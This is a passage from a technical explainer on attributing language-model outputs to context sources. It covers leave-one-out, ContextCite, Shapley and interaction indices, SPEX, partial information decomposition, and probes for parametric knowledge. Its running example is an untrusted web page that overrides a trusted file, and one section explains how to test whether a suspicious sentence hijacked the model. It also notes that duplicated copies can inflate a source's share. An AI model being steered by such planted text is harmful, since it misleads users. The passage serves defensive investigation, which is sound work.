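For a small target error ε, the number of calls it needs is proportional to

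√(log(1/ε)) / ε

or to the number of tokens, if that is smaller. With 99% probability, every estimate is then within a constant multiple of ε of the true value. For ε = 0.01 the formula gives about 215, before the constant factor, whether the prompt has ten thousand tokens or a million. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can guarantee this accuracy for all stable functions with fewer calls, apart from a constant factor.

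These calls take more computation than ordinary ones because each also calculates derivatives, which requires access to the model's internals. The guarantee also depends on the stability assumption. The researchers tested this assumption on Llama-3.2-1B and found that the coefficients shrank in a way consistent with stability, but this model is far smaller than those behind most assistants. They also note that there is no agreed way to build the dimmer switch, and that some ways would not be stable. Theirs gradually masks a token from the attention heads, so the result applies to masking a token, which may have a different effect from deleting it.

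### Testing removal with more removal

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compare attribution methods with two measures that Trinh and colleagues also use. The top-k log-probability drop measures how much the log-probability of the response falls after the investigator deletes the k sources with the highest scores:

drop = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without the top k sources)

A bigger drop means that the method found more influential sources.

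The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests all the scores together. Park and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to evaluate methods that attribute outputs to training data. The investigator deletes random sets of sources and, each time, adds up the scores of the sources that remain. In the arena example, a context with the fan page and the venue file gets 5.03 − 0.24 = 4.79, and a context with only the instruction gets 0.46, so the method predicts that "9,100" is more likely in the first context. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response in those contexts. Because the LDS compares only rankings, a method can get a perfect score of 1 and still misjudge the size of every effect.

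Both measures delete sources, which is the operation they are supposed to evaluate. With k = 1, the drop is the leave-one-out effect of the source the method ranked first. If exact leave-one-out uses the same sources and the same kind of deletion, no other method can beat it. The LDS tests whether a sum of scores predicts the results of random deletions, and ContextCite fits its weights to do nearly the same thing.

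The comparison by Trinh and colleagues shows the consequences. They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, which combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar internal vectors. Their three datasets were TyDiQA (questions about Wikipedia articles), HotpotQA, and CNN/Daily Mail (news articles to summarize). These are the results for ContextCite and AttriBoT, with the top-1 drop first and the LDS second:

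| Model | Method | TyDiQA | HotpotQA | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ContextCite | 64.2 / 0.97 | 41.7 / 0.87 | 52.8 / 0.94 |
| | AttriBoT | 38.9 / 0.88 | 23.3 / 0.76 | 52.5 / 0.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | ContextCite | 61.7 / 0.96 | 45.2 / 0.87 | 51.9 / 0.94 |
| | AttriBoT | 99.8 / 0.94 | 92.2 / 0.85 | 104.9 / 0.87 |
| Qwen3 32B | ContextCite | 40.9 / 0.90 | 26.5 / 0.77 | 55.9 / 0.85 |
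| | AttriBoT | 41.1 / 0.88 | 27.0 / 0.75 | 64.0 / 0.84 |

ContextCite had the highest LDS of the four methods in all nine combinations of model and dataset. AttriBoT had the largest top-1 drop in all six combinations that used a Qwen model. TokenShapley, which relies on internal vectors instead of the probability of the response, had the lowest LDS throughout, between 0.11 and 0.56. Trinh and colleagues conclude that these measures tend to favor methods that share their assumptions.

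The Llama 3 8B results fit this explanation less well. On TyDiQA, ContextCite's top-1 drop was 64.2 and AttriBoT's was 38.9, although under equal conditions exact leave-one-out could not score lower than ContextCite on this measure. Either AttriBoT's shortcuts made it less accurate here, or the two methods ran under somewhat different conditions.

A high LDS is good evidence that a method can predict what happens when someone deletes text, so the circularity is harmless if that is the aim. The circularity becomes a problem when people treat a high LDS as evidence that the method has found the sources the model used.

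Trinh and colleagues propose another measure, which combines their tests of necessity and sufficiency and therefore depends on whether the model still answers correctly. On a set of cybersecurity questions, TracLLM ranked first on this measure in seven of nine settings. Using this measure changes which methods look best, but it still involves removing text.

Planted text offers a more independent check because the researchers know where it is, but it is not always what caused the output, as the article about the protester shows. Scores can also be checked against human judgments. On HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues compared scores with sentences that people had marked as important, and found that a 300-fold speedup lowered AttriBoT's ranking accuracy by only 10%. But people mark the sentences that support an answer, and the model may have reached the answer another way.

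### What else a deletion changes

Deleting a source removes its information, but it may also leave a text unlike anything the model would normally read, which may account for some of the change in probability. This should matter more for ContextCite than for leave-one-out, because with 200 passages a random ContextCite context keeps only about 100, while leave-one-out keeps 199. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, met a version of this problem when they trained a separate network to pick out influential sentences. They warn that masked inputs can differ from what a model has learned to handle, so they also train on the language model's answers to some of the masked prompts.

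Deleting a passage also moves everything after it closer to the start of the context. If the investigator deletes a 1,000-token document that comes before the fan page, the page moves 1,000 tokens closer to the start. A model may use a passage differently in a different position, and the investigator would then mistake the effect of the move for the influence of the deleted document.

Removing a sentence can also make a reference in another sentence unclear. Suppose the fan page reads: "The Halden Arena reopened in 2025. It now has 9,100 seats." Without the first sentence, "it" could refer to any building, and the model may no longer connect the figure with the arena. The first sentence would then get a high score although it contains no seat count. This is a real dependence, since the model needed that sentence to interpret the next one, but the score doesn't show that the sentence supplied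 the figure. Using whole documents as sources avoids most of these cases but makes the attributions less precise.

Researchers can reduce such side effects by choosing carefully what to delete. In HotpotQA, where every document has a title, Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the title as long as any of the document's sentences remain, so that no sentence appears without its title. Removing the last sentence also removes the title, so the measured effect includes both.

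They also describe deletion as a design choice, since one could replace a source with a placeholder instead. A placeholder of the same length keeps later text in its original position, as masking can. But a note such as "document removed" adds the information that something is missing, which might make the model more cautious. That caution would also lower the probability of "9,100".

Replacing the source with similar text avoids the gap but measures only the effect of what changed. For example, if the investigator changes only 9,100 to 9,200 on the fan page, the "9" should remain likely while "100" becomes very unlikely. Deleting the page makes both unlikely. The score may also partly measure the influence of the substitute page, since the model may respond if that page contradicts the venue file in some other way.

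To test a suspected attack, it is often most useful to replace the page with a copy that lacks only the suspicious sentence. Deleting the whole page would also remove legitimate information, so a large effect would not show whether the page hijacked the model or merely informed it. If removing only the sentence makes the harmful output much less likely, the sentence is probably the cause. This test requires the investigator to already suspect a particular sentence, and a quick search with one of the methods that need less compute can help find it.

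## Outputs that either source, or only both, would produce

Deleting one document at a time can mislead when documents repeat each other or when the output needs both. Running the model with both of two sources, each alone, and neither shows why. Here T is the trusted venue file, U is the untrusted fan page, and every run includes the user's question and the company's instruction. The output's score is v, where 1 means the model would certainly produce the output and 0 means it would not.

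### One answer, three explanations

- **Redundant sources.** Both documents list 9,100 seats, so the model answers "9,100" if it has either one.
- **Joint dependence.** The file lists 8,400 seats before the refurbishment, and the page reports that the refurbishment added 700. The model answers "9,100" only if it has both.
- **Independent addition.** The answer contains a seat count, which only the file supplies, and a number of parking spaces, which only the page supplies. Here v is the share of these two statements that the model would make.

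| | v(neither) | v(T) | v(U) | v(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The next table gives four quantities for the file. They are the same for the page, because v(T) and v(U) are equal in each case.

| | Redundant | Joint | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of T alone: v(T) − v(neither) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
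| Leave-one-out effect of T: v(both) − v(U) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Shapley value of T: average of the two rows above | (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5 |
| Interaction term: v(both) − v(T) − v(U) + v(neither) | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 |

The effect of T alone tests whether T is sufficient, and the leave-one-out effect tests whether it is necessary. With two sources, the Shapley value is the average of these two effects, so it is 0.5 in all three cases. An equal split therefore doesn't show how the sources combine. The fan page gets the same score whether or not the model would still give the answer without it.

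The interaction term is a source's leave-one-out effect minus its effect alone, so it keeps the information that the average loses. Leave-one-out also separates these three cases, but it gives 0 to both a redundant document and one the model ignored.

### Why the Shapley value divides the joint part

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a shared cost or gain among the participants. For n sources, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, give it as

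φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of the other sources, including the empty set, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of these sets that are the same size as S. Equivalently, an investigator could add the sources one at a time in every possible order and average the change in v from adding source i.

Four axioms lead to this formula:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to v(all sources) − v(no sources).
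- **Null feature:** a source that never changes v gets a score of 0.
- **Symmetry:** two sources that have the same effect in every combination get the same score.
- **Linearity:** if v is the sum of two functions, each source's score is the sum of its scores for those functions.

The completeness axiom forces a method with one score per source to divide the joint part between the sources. Under joint dependence, the output's score rises by 1 only when both documents are present, so the two sources' scores must add up to 1. Completeness alone would allow 1 and 0, or 0.9 and 0.1, but symmetry requires equal scores of 0.5. Leave-one-out doesn't satisfy completeness, because its scores add up to 0 for redundant sources and 2 for joint dependence, although the output's score rises by 1 in both cases.

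If a method may also score the pair, completeness no longer requires dividing the credit between the documents. In the joint case, each document then gets a score of 0 and the pair gets 1.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the function x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂ to criticize equal division. When both variables rise from 0 to 2, the function rises from 0 to 2¹⁰¹, and the Shapley value credits each variable with half. They find this intuitively wrong, since x₁ enters the product a hundred times. A method based on gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101. But that method relies on values of the variables between 0 and 2, and a document in a prompt is normally either present or absent.

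### When one source suppresses another

In the original arena example, the model would answer "8,400" from the venue file alone, but the fan page makes it answer "9,100" instead. The scores for "8,400" are then 0 with neither document, 1 with the file, 0 with the page and 0 with both:

- The leave-one-out effect of the file is 0 − 0 = 0, and that of the page is 0 − 1 = −1.
- The Shapley value of the file is ((1 − 0) + (0 − 0)) / 2 = 0.5, and that of the page is ((0 − 0) + (0 − 1)) / 2 = −0.5.
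- The interaction term is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1.

The interaction term is also −1 for redundant sources, so a negative interaction can mean either that the page repeats the file or that it overrides the file. The Shapley values distinguish these cases because the page's value is positive when it repeats the file and negative when it overrides the file.

An investigator who scores only the answer the model wrote would not see that one source had suppressed content from another. Scoring "9,100" attributes the answer entirely to the page, which is accurate but doesn't show that the page displaced the trusted figure in the file. If the page caused the model to leave out a warning, there would be no warning text to score. Finding suppression requires scoring an output that the model did not produce, so the investigator needs some idea of what is missing.

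A page can suppress an output without being malicious. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a finding by Shi and colleagues that irrelevant context can significantly harm a language model's output.

### The interaction depends on the scale

Suppose an output has probability 0.005 with neither document, 0.05 with either one alone, and 0.5 with both. Each document multiplies the probability by ten, whether or not the other is present, so the interaction term is 0 when the score is a log-probability. When the score is the probability itself, the interaction term is 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.405, which looks like strong joint dependence.

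Both results are valid, but an interaction term means little unless the investigator states its scale. Probabilities are suited to measuring how often the assistant would give the answer, while log-probabilities are better for testing whether each document counts as separate evidence for the model.

### From two sources to many

The Möbius transform extends the interaction term to any number of sources. It gives each set S of sources a coefficient:

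a(S) = Σ_L (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L)

where L runs over all the subsets of S, including the empty set and S itself. For two sources the coefficients are v(neither), v(T) − v(neither), v(U) − v(neither) and the interaction term. Adding up the coefficients of S and all its subsets gives back v(S), so the transform loses no information.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also express the Shapley value in these coefficients. Each source receives its own coefficient plus an equal share of the coefficient of every larger set that contains it. In the redundant case the file gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and in the joint case it gets 0 + 1/2 = 1/2.

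With more than two sources, the sign is harder to interpret. Suppose three documents all list 9,100 seats and any one of them is enough to produce the answer. Each document has a coefficient of 1, each pair has −1, and the set of three has 1 − 3 + 3 − 0 = 1. These add up to 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as they should. The coefficient of the set of three is positive even though the documents are completely redundant.

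The interaction between two of these documents also depends on whether the third is present. Without the third, the interaction is −1. With it, the answer is already available to the model, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Interaction indices differ in how they combine these values into one number per pair. The Shapley interaction index averages over the possible backgrounds and gives −0.5. The Shapley-Taylor index of order two gives no scores to groups larger than pairs. It divides the coefficient for all three documents together equally among the three pairs, which gives −1 + 1/3, or about −0.67.

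Similar differences appear with real models. *Faith-Shap* (2022), which introduces another index, compares several indices on a sentence that ends "completely blown away". The score for "blown" and "away" together is 0.293 with the paper's own index, 0.345 with Shapley-Taylor and 0.318 with the Shapley interaction index. All three scores indicate that the two words reinforce each other, but the highest-scoring item differs between indices. In the paper's own index, it is the single word "remember".

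A context with n sources has 2ⁿ subsets, and each has its own coefficient. Twenty sources have about a million subsets, and 200 have about 10⁶⁰. Restricting the search to subsets of two or three sources still leaves 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples when there are 200 sources.

### What a linear surrogate does with an interaction

ContextCite avoids this problem by fitting one weight per source, so it has no term for a pair. Fitting a linear function to the four scores in the two-document example, by ordinary least squares, shows what happens to the interaction:

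| Documents present | Redundant: actual | Redundant: linear fit | Joint: actual | Joint: linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| T only | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| U only | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

Both fits give each document a weight of 0.5. Half of the interaction goes into each weight, and the rest goes into the constant term and the errors. The overall error is the same in both cases, so a measure of fit would show that something is missing but not what. The pattern of errors does show it: with one document present, the fit is too low for redundant sources and too high for joint dependence. (ContextCite fits log-odds, but it divides interactions on that scale in the same way.)

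With more sources, if the fit counts every combination equally, each source's weight is its Banzhaf value, which is its average effect over all combinations of the others. If an answer needs three documents, each one matters only when the other two are present, which is one of the four combinations of those two. Its Banzhaf value is 1/4, while its Shapley value is 1/3. The three Banzhaf values add up to 3/4 rather than 1, so the Banzhaf value doesn't satisfy completeness.

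A small sample can miss an interaction. Suppose a context contains five copies of the same figure and the investigator keeps each copy with probability 1/2. On average, one context in 32 will have none of the copies. In a sample of 32 contexts, there is about a 36% chance that every context contains at least one copy. The answer would then never change, and all five copies would look irrelevant.

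### Searching for the few interactions that matter

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds interactions among about 1,000 inputs without testing every combination. The method assumes that only a few interactions are large and that these involve few inputs.

SPEX replaces the Möbius coefficients with Fourier coefficients, which are less sensitive to noise. The Fourier coefficient of a set compares the model's score when an even number of the set's members are present with its score when an odd number are. For two sources, the pair's coefficient is (v(neither) − v(T) − v(U) + v(both)) / 4, which is a quarter of the interaction term.

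The search has three steps:

1. Mask chosen combinations of inputs, in a pattern that adds the coefficients together in groups. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient.
2. Shift the masks in a planned way. Each shift either flips the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which inputs the coefficient involves. The sequence of flips identifies those inputs.
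3. Decode the sequence with an error-correcting code, like those that recover messages from noisy transmissions. Subtract each coefficient found from the other groups that contain it, and repeat.

The experiments used about 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂(n) masks for n inputs, or roughly 25,500 calls to the model for 100 inputs and 38,300 for 1,000. The number of calls grows slowly with the length of the context but is high even for short contexts.

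Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on movie reviews with DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and on two question-answering datasets with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They masked parts of the input at random and measured how much of the variation in the model's output each method could predict. SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that give each part of the input a single score. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

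They also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. Asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, the model incorrectly answered "False" 92.1% of the time. Single-word scores attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the usual version of the puzzle, which contains this combination of words.

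In another test, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that processes images and text, described a picture of a dog with a basketball. SPEX found negative interactions between parts of the dog, which Kang and colleagues interpret as redundancy. That is plausible for parts of one animal, but with documents that might contradict each other, an investigator would have to rule out suppression before concluding that they are redundant.

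### Fewer calls with a proxy

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model calls by using a pattern in the interactions. When a language model's output depends on an interaction among three inputs, it usually also depends on smaller sets drawn from those three. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, removing one input from an important interaction left another important interaction more than 80% of the time.

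ProxySPEX masks random combinations of inputs and records the language model's scores. It trains gradient-boosted decision trees, which are good at learning hierarchical interactions, to predict the scores from the masks. It then extracts the interactions from the trees without calling the language model again. About 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to reproduce the trees' predictions.

On the sentiment and captioning tasks, ProxySPEX reached the same accuracy as SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. Butler and colleagues also tested it on question answering with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 3.1 models. Across their four datasets, it predicted the models' outputs about 15–25% better than LASSO, the linear method behind ContextCite. ProxySPEX kept improving with more masks after LASSO had stopped. The experiments' formula gives between about 1,300 and 5,300 masks for a context of 100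 sentences.

The assumed hierarchy holds for redundancy and joint dependence, because in each case the Fourier coefficients of the single sources are as large as the pair's. It fails when either source alone produces an output but the two together do not. For example, the assistant might state a seat count without a caveat if it reads either document alone, but add a caveat if it reads both and they disagree. The score for an answer without a caveat is then 0 with neither document, 1 with either alone and 0 with both. The coefficient of each single document is 0, while the pair's is large. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that their trees do worse on functions without a hierarchy.

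Any proxy also adds its own errors, since its interactions are computed from the trees rather than the language model. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) estimate the interactions in the difference between the proxy and the model and add them to the proxy's. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs. But the correction becomes unreliable for larger interactions. For interactions of up to k sources among n, they recommend it only if n is below 30 or the number of model calls is far greater than nᵏ⁻¹. For triples among 200 passages, that means far more than 40,000 calls.

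### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, tries to measure redundancy and joint dependence separately. It starts from mutual information, I(A; T), which measures how much knowing source T reduces uncertainty about the output A. It then divides the information that two sources provide into four non-negative parts: what only T provides, what only U provides, what both provide (redundant information), and what they provide only together (synergistic information):

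I(A; T) = Red + Uni(T)

I(A; U) = Red + Uni(U)

I(A; T, U) = Red + Uni(T) + Uni(U) + Syn

Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives

I(A; T, U) − I(A; T) − I(A; U) = Syn − Red

This difference resembles the interaction term, and it can be 0 when both parts are large. An example in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) shows how. The target consists of three random bits. One source contains the first bit, the second bit and an encrypted copy of the third, and the other source contains the second bit and the key. The sources provide two bits and one bit separately, and three bits together. The difference is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, although one bit is redundant and another is synergistic. (Some papers reverse the sign. In *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026), a positive value means redundancy.)

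The same cancellation can happen in the arena example. Suppose an answer contains two statements, one that either document would produce and one that requires both. The first statement scores 0, 1, 1, 1 and the second scores 0, 0, 0, 1. Their average is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, the same as the scores for independent addition. An investigator who scores only the whole answer could not distinguish this mixture from independent addition, which is a good reason to score each statement separately.

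The decomposition has three equations and four unknowns, so ordinary information theory can't determine the parts. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains that someone has to choose a definition of redundant, unique or synergistic information, which then determines the other parts.

One definition of redundancy takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about each possible output, then averages these minimums. This can count different facts as shared. Suppose the output consists of two independent random bits, one from each source. Each source provides one bit of information about every output, so the definition gives one bit of redundancy, although the sources have nothing in common.

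A definition by Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) avoids this result and finds no redundancy in the example with two bits. It considers every way the two sources could be related to each other while each keeps its actual relationship to the output. The lowest total information among these arrangements is the part that doesn't require synergy, and any information above it is synergistic. *Skip-It?* (2025) calls this group's definition of unique information widely accepted, but *Explicit Formula for Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) proposes a different one that needs no search over arrangements. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) still describes redundancy as challenging to define and compute.

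Researchers have used the decomposition to check whether language models have forgotten material and to study redundancy and synergy inside them. The application closest to attribution is in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026), which uses attention masks to restrict what a language model can read and measures how much each source raises the log-likelihood of a particular text. In its illustration, two witnesses both say that a thief is a man, but one also mentions glasses and the other a striped shirt. It takes both descriptions to identify the suspect.

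Measuring individual outputs suits attribution better than averaging over many. But a source can make an individual output less likely, as the fan page does with "8,400", and a decomposition into four non-negative parts has no obvious way to represent that decrease.

### One share or a separate interaction?

Giving each source a single share makes the most sense when something, such as money, has to be divided among the sources. *MaxShapley* (2025) proposes Shapley values as a fair way to credit sources in generative search, where a model writes an answer from web pages. A payment scheme needs shares that add up to the total, and completeness guarantees this. Single scores are also easier to read, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret.

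However, the fairness of the shares depends on the value function v. MaxShapley has a language model split the answer into key points and rate how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources for a key point is the highest rating among those sources. This handles redundancy, but if two documents support a figure only when combined, neither gets a high rating, so the pair's value stays low. The ratings also don't measure whether the model used a source, only how well the source supports the answer.

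Shares also depend on how many documents contain the same information. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for one query tend to overlap. If the venue file and one copy of the fan page both list 9,100 seats, the untrusted share is 50%. With three copies of the fan page, each of the four documents has a Shapley value of 1/4, and the untrusted share rises to 75%. Anyone who can publish more copies can therefore change the shares, even though the trusted file alone would still produce the answer.

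For questions of trust, the interaction is worth reporting separately. An answer that would survive without the fan page and one that depends on it call for different decisions, and a share of 50% fits both. Reporting it can also be cheap. An investigator can treat all the trusted documents as one source and all the untrusted documents as another, so that four runs of the model are enough. This also removes the effect of extra copies. The four scores are the clearest thing to report, but the two Shapley values, the interaction term and v(neither) contain the same information. For instance,

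v(T) = v(neither) + φ_T − (interaction term) / 2

which gives 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for redundant sources and 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for joint dependence.

Grouping the documents hides how those within a group combine. If the four scores show that the answer depends on the untrusted group, the investigator still has to find out whether the effect comes from one page or from several combined. Splitting that group in two and testing each half with the trusted documents takes only two more runs, since the investigator already has the scores with the whole group and with none of it.

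## When the model already knows what the context says

When we compare trusted and untrusted documents as two groups, one run uses no documents. If the model still answers "9,100" in that run, it probably learned the figure in training. Deleting the fan page then changes almost nothing, even if no other document lists the figure, but this doesn't show whether the model copied the figure from the page or recalled it.

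### Why the weights are not one more source

The weights cannot be scored as a source in the same way as a document. An investigator can score a document by deleting it and running the same model again, but the weights carry out the whole computation, so deleting them would leave no model to run.

The useful comparison would be with an otherwise identical model that lacks the seating figure. Such a model is hard to produce because no single parameter encodes a fact, as Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) point out in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*.

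Running the model without documents is easier, but it shows only what the model can do unaided. Suppose the probability of "9,100" is 0.90 with no documents and 0.95 with the fan page. The model might recall the figure in both runs and become slightly more confident when the page agrees. It might also copy the figure whenever a page supplies it and recall it only when none does. Both explanations would fit these numbers.

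Some researchers settle such cases by definition. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) run a model with and without the context. They label a token as contextual if it appears in the context, and as coming from the weights if the model prefers it in the run without context. The figure 9,100 meets both conditions, so its label would depend on which rule takes precedence, not on how the model produced it.

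Since removing a fact is hard, an investigator could instead add one, and compare the model before and after it learns the fact.

### Adding knowledge to the weights

Trinh and colleagues took this approach to test ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. Their benchmark, WMDP-Cyber++, contains 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question comes with six segments of text, three from a corpus that the researchers used for fine-tuning (further training) and three from a corpus that they held out. They built each context in three steps:

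1. Cut both corpora into passages of 500 tokens, and search each corpus for the ten passages closest to the question and its correct answer.
2. Have GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rate the passages for relevance, and keep the best three from each corpus.
3. Shuffle the six passages and have GPT-4o join them into one coherent document, with markers that record where each part came from.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that are added to them. The fine-tuning clearly added relevant knowledge, since accuracy on the questions without any context rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B.

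To see how this affected the attributions, Trinh and colleagues ranked the six segments with each method before and after fine-tuning. They compared the two rankings using rank-biased overlap. This measure takes the share of segments that the rankings have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, and adds up these shares with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Identical rankings score 1, or very nearly 1. The results were:

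| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

These scores are low. Two random orders of six segments would share, on average, 1/6 of their top one, 2/6 of their top two, and so on. That gives a score of 0.31 to 0.33, depending on how the calculation treats ranks beyond the sixth, so 0.34 is close to chance.

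A consistent ranking can still be a bad one, since a method could make the same mistakes twice. Trinh and colleagues therefore also apply their combined test of necessity and sufficiency to the base model (the model before fine-tuning). Let Acc be the share of questions that the model answers correctly. For the k segments with the highest scores,

sufficiency = (Acc(top k only) − Acc(no context)) / (Acc(full context) − Acc(no context))

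necessity = (Acc(full context) − Acc(without top k)) / (Acc(full context) − Acc(no context))

and the score for the method is the square root of their product. With Llama 3 8B and k = 1, TracLLM's values were 0.50 and 0.75, which gives 0.61. With Qwen3 32B, ContextCite's top segment recovered 0.57 of the benefit of the full context by itself, but removing it lost only 0.07, so the score was 0.20. The other five segments mostly made up for the missing one.

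Some of these values may be based on only a few questions. With Llama 3 8B, every sufficiency and necessity value for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM is a multiple of one eighth after rounding, which suggests that the full context added only about eight correct answers.

Trinh and colleagues take the harmonic mean of this score and ranking consistency, which rewards stable rankings even when the rankings should have changed. This can change which method scores higher. With Qwen3 8B and k = 3, TracLLM found the needed segments better than TokenShapley (0.65 against 0.53), but TokenShapley scored slightly higher on the combined measure (0.47 against 0.45) because its rankings changed less.

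The researchers also tested whether they could tell from the scores which segments came from the fine-tuning corpus, using only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without context and the base model could not. They converted each method's scores into a label for every segment, either "in-weight" for the fine-tuning corpus or "in-context" for the held-out corpus. Random labels would be right half the time, and the best result was 52%, from TokenShapley with Llama 3 8B.

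### Do these results show that attribution fails?

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the four methods give unfaithful attributions when the model's weights already contain the information in the context. There are several reasons to doubt this conclusion.

If the model now answers from its weights, a low score is accurate, as with the pandas passage, so a changed ranking may be correct. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM generally fell after fine-tuning. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, perhaps because it doesn't use the probability of the response.

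Some of the reordering may also have nothing to do with the added knowledge. All six segments are relevant to the question, so several may have nearly equal scores, and a small change could reorder them. Fine-tuning the model on unrelated text and ranking the segments again would show how much of the reordering comes from the new knowledge.

The conversion from scores to labels is another weak point, because Trinh and colleagues had to invent it. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they label a segment "in-context" if it has at least one sixth of the total positive score. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they divide each positive score by the highest one to get s, and label the segment "in-context" if s is positive and

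s ≥ p₀ (1 − s)

where p₀ measures how well the model can produce the response without context. If p₀ is 1, a segment needs at least half the top score.

Both rules treat a low score as a sign that the weights already hold the information. But redundant segments also get low scores. If two held-out segments describe the same attack, AttriBoT's rule could label both "in-weight", even if the model had never encountered the attack in training. The rules can't be the whole explanation, though, because when Trinh and colleagues tried every possible threshold with the two 8-billion-parameter models, the scores still separated the two kinds of segment no better than chance.

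The labels are a bigger problem, because they record where a text came from and not what the model used. The fine-tuned model could answer every question in this test without any context, so it didn't need the held-out segments either. Suppose a model learned the figure 9,100 from one fan site and is then given a page from another fan site that was not in its training data. It doesn't need either page in its context to give the figure, so a perfect measure of dependence could score both near zero, and would then do no better than chance at telling them apart.

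The models may have already seen the held-out segments in their original training. Trinh and colleagues controlled only the fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that developers don't disclose what the original training included. Leaving out questions that the base model could answer reduces this problem, but a model can fail a question about a passage and still have learned much of its content.

The experiment shows that an attribution score depends on both the document and the model. An investigator would therefore need to recalculate the scores after the assistant is updated, even if the documents stay the same.

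### Probes for recalled and copied answers

Brink and colleagues tried to find out which source a model used by collecting answers for which only one source was available, then looking for a difference in the model's internal vectors. They built a dataset called AttriWiki for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

1. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, chose up to three named entities, such as people or places, from each Wikipedia passage.
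2. The researchers used three different prompts to test whether the target model could name the entity without seeing its name. If any prompt succeeded, they counted the entity as known.
3. For a known entity, GPT-4o mini removed every mention of it from the passage, so the target model had to recall the name. For an unknown entity, the name stayed in the passage, and GPT-4o mini removed a different entity so that both groups contained edited text.
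4. GPT-4o mini added an unfinished sentence that called for the name, and the target model completed it.

Answers about known entities were labeled "parametric" (from the weights), and those about unknown entities were labeled "contextual". Each dataset has about 24,000 to 27,000 examples.

The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input. Their main probe calculates a weighted average h of the vectors from all layers and estimates the probability that the answer is parametric as

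p = σ(w · h + b)

where the function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the vector w, the number b and the weight of each layer.

On new examples, this probe reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, here averaged over the two classes) of 0.91–0.92 using the vectors for the first word-piece of the answer, and 0.94–0.96 using those for the last piece of the name. Classifiers given only the text of the passage reached about 0.65–0.67, so the wording helps predict the labels but doesn't explain most of the probe's success.

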